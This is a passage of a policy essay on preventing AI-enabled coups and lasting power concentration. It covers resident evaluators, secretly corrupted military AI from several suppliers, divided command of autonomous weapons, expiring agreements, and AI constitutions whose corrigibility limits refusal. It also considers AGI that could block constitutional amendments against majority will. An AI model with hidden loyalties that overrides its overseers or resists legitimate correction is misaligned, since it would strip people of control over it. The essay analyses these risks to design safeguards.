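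Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal authority and the METR staff have only an agreement with the company they are examining. An executive who wanted to hide something could keep it outside the agreed scope or call it confidential. The evaluators could still tell the public that the company had shut them out, which is more than outsiders could have done before. Amodei proposes legislation that would require resident evaluators, so a company could no longer remove them on its own. A government planning the coup could still replace them with its own people.

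For this reason, Davidson and colleagues want developers to share information with officials and with legislators from all major parties. They also want whistleblowers to be protected, and models to alert several independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup.

### Sharing access and splitting command

Secret loyalties would matter less if nobody had exclusive use of the best AI. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing different abilities with different groups. The public could use AI that gives political and strategic advice, since it would probably do little harm if widely available. People who secure critical systems would get hacking tools first, as happened with Mythos. AI that designs weapons would stay restricted, but several branches of government would oversee it.

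Even if both had access to the same model, a president with a data centre could run far more copies than an opposition leader with a subscription. Davidson and colleagues recognise this and want rules against misuse wherever computing power is concentrated. A president could also declare the best model a military secret. In that case, Davidson and colleagues would at least have outsiders monitor its use, though the president could object to that too on grounds of secrecy.

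Governments could also buy military AI from several companies, so that no single developer could turn the whole army against the state. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10% chance of having secretly corrupted its systems. With one supplier, the risk of a coup is 10%. With three, it falls to 2.8% if a coup requires at least two corrupted suppliers. But small forces have carried out coups while everyone else stood aside. If one corrupted supplier is enough, having three raises the risk to 27%. The safeguard therefore works only if the other suppliers' machines would resist the coup.

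The suppliers also have to be independent in practice. If all three used the same developer's AI to design their robots, that developer could corrupt all of the robots. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the suppliers to use AI from several developers for the design work too.

Even autonomous weapons that always obeyed the law would be dangerous under one commander, so control of them could be divided. Junior officers could each control a small group of weapons, so that a general could assemble a large force only by persuading them. Alternatively, large groups could act together only if several senior people approved the order, and a court might be able to veto it. Davidson and colleagues also raise the possibility of forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens.

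A patient ruler could defeat either arrangement by promoting loyal officers until all the required signatures came from them, but such purges take time and people can see them happening. Davidson and colleagues also propose an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. The switch would need the same protection as the weapons, since a plotter who controlled it could disable the units that opposed him.

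### Agreements that expire

A legitimate government might also set up something that nobody could later undo, so permanence calls for different remedies. In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson went further and argued that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years".

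MacAskill's more practical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements. After five years they started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

A twenty-year limit on a law could be far too long if AI greatly accelerated events, so MacAskill suggests that the law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. If the world's computation doubled every year, a law set to expire after twenty years' worth at the starting rate would come up for renewal after about four years.

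Legislators can give a law an expiry date, but their successors can remove that date. A ruler could also hold a sham vote on renewal, or keep enforcing the law after it expires. Intelsat's members were sovereign states that could have refused the permanent agreements, but citizens facing an AGI-run police force might have no such choice, unless its developers had also trained the AGI to stop enforcing the law when it expired.

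Some decisions about space could wait. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country with a brief technological lead could claim resources in space and outgrow every rival without a war. MacAskill proposes restrictions that might take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. New laws could also require international agreement before anyone travelled beyond the solar system or claimed resources there. He thinks such a requirement would meet little resistance now, since governments regard large-scale settlement as remote.

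A treaty on space resources would be hard to enforce later. The United States currently takes a permissive view of private companies extracting resources in space, and a leading country could withdraw from the treaty just when it began to matter. Once probes had left for other stars, a new government might be unable to call them back.

MacAskill would also like to slow the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that could follow once AI takes over AI research. He thinks the leaders of the United States and China would both prefer this, because an economy that doubled every six months could threaten anyone now in power. Each might still be tempted to race ahead while the other held back. But if they could observe each other and respond repeatedly, cheating would bring retaliation, so cooperating could be in both countries' interest.

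Limits on new power stations would suit this arrangement, because power stations are easy to see and slow to build. Software is much harder to monitor. If a few months of secret progress gave one side an unbeatable lead, the other could not retaliate. A ruler who expected to gain such a lead would therefore have little reason to keep the agreement. MacAskill acknowledges this incentive to break commitments, though he expects spies to discover most cheating.

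### Joint projects and shared ownership

Slower development would not settle who controlled the result. MacAskill argues that a project that built superintelligence might become something like a world government, with its board deciding what the AI should do and when to change its instructions. He therefore favours a multilateral project, even one limited to the United States and a few allies, or a national project that spread power widely within the country.

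The participating governments would have to agree on how to share command, and the country hosting the data centres could try to seize them. Its partners would have protection beyond a treaty if they controlled essential parts of the chip supply chain. The host government could occupy a laboratory within hours, but it might need years to replace factories in Taiwan and the Netherlands. MacAskill wants other democracies to strengthen their position by building more data centres and chip factories.

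Davidson and colleagues are more wary of a single project and would avoid one unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. If a government went ahead with one anyway, they would want courts, legislators and, ideally, allied countries to oversee it, and several companies to sell access to its models.

OpenAI has also come out against the concentration of power in a few companies, though it is one of those companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave development to companies but encourage people around the world to buy shares in them, under rules from the host government. Bostrom considers this more practical than a new international project. It would spread the profits more widely, but it wouldn't give shareholders command of the AI. If the host government took over the company,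 a pension fund in Kenya could sue for its money but couldn't stop the government from using AI-controlled drones. The host could also cancel foreigners' shares, which is why the model includes protection against expropriation.

MacAskill suggests another bargain, in which China lets the United States lead in return for a credible promise to share power and benefits. He argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. The expected share is the same, so the argument works only for leaders who would gain little from the last fifth. Most people would be satisfied with 80% of unimaginable wealth, but the rulers it is most important to restrain, those who think their doctrine must govern everyone, might not be.

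### The lock-in paradox

People may want some safeguards that no one can undo, since temporary agreements can be cancelled and joint projects can be seized. In a passage that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions and ideas to "prevent a more thorough-going lock-in of values". He expects that if nobody did, the ideologies best at gaining military power would eliminate the rest.

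MacAskill's ideal is a long reflection, perhaps lasting many centuries, in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He wants to protect free speech so that better ideas can spread. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market.

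Hanson thinks these remedies could cause the problem they are meant to prevent. Someone would need enough power to make a growing nation stop. Competition might eventually make values converge too, but Hanson guesses that they would converge much faster under central bodies that could regulate competition. He suspects that many people favour such bodies because they think today's values are best and fear those values would lose a fair contest. He doesn't count MacAskill among them, but says that MacAskill doesn't even consider the risk from his own proposals.

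The objection is strong against a centuries-long reflection under a world authority. It is weak against a rule to buy robots from three companies, because an ordinary state could enforce that rule and it leaves everyone involved with less power. But Hanson's alternative has a similar problem. If one competitor defeated all the others, it would also become a central power, and nobody would have designed it to allow dissent.

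### Who may amend the constitution?

Suppose a democracy puts an AGI in command of its army and trains it to uphold the national constitution. A popular president's party then wins an enormous majority and votes to abolish elections, following every rule for amending the constitution.

If the AGI accepts the amendment, one landslide has made the president's rule permanent, and the army will enforce it. If the AGI refuses, it saves the elections by treating part of the constitution as unamendable, which is an example of MacAskill's paradox. But the country then has a commander that no majority can overrule, which is the kind of power Hanson fears, and it is just as hard to remove when it is defending democracy.

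Anthropic has chosen to keep Claude's constitution easy to change. Askell and Carlsmith give the final say to the company's official decision-making processes, and Claude should not resist when those processes correct, retrain or shut it down. If a group inside Anthropic bypassed those processes, its instructions would lose their authority. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, agrees that it is "very obviously too early" to make amendments difficult. Claude may still have undetected flaws, which people can repair only if it does not resist.

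This weakens the promise to refuse Anthropic itself. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review commentary, identifies this right of conscientious objection as the document's most striking feature. Claude could refuse an executive's order to help with a coup. If the company's official processes then approved retraining Claude to be more obedient, it could object but should not sabotage the retraining. The rule would therefore protect much better against a rogue executive than against a board that had joined him. Lawfare makes a related criticism, that a true constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, which Anthropic's does not set out to do.

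The AGI in the example would also have to interpret its constitution. Davidson and colleagues consider three ways to settle unclear cases, and someone could exploit each of them. If the AGI followed the drafters' intentions, they could have wishes that nobody else had noticed in the text. If it obeyed a court, the judges could stage a coup by ruling that all power belonged to them. Human soldiers would ignore such a ruling, but an AGI trained to defer completely would carry it out. If it relied on its own reading of the text, a clever lawyer might find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the AGI could predict what the judges would say if they were acting in good faith, and they want developers to test it on a huge number of strange cases first.

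A compromise would be to let the people change anything, but slowly. The AGI might accept the end of elections only if two successive legislatures approved it, with a free election in between. The president would then have to face voters who knew what he intended. This would still entrench the procedure, but not the rest of the constitution.

Jefferson's rule could limit even that. After 19 years the AGI would hand the army back to human officers unless the voters renewed its command. But a country that had relied on the AGI for that long might have no officers left, which would leave the voters little choice but to renew. To keep the choice real, the country would have to keep training people for jobs it didn't need them to do.

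Voters might also someday have to decide whether AIs can vote. Askell and Carlsmith describe today's close human oversight as a stage, and say Anthropic will aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. OpenAI's leaders say their "core belief" is that AI should ensure people remain in control of the future. An AGI that treated human control as temporary might accept an amendment giving AIs the vote, but one that treated it as a founding principle might block the amendment even if most humans supported it, which would keep humans in charge of more capable minds against their own wishes.
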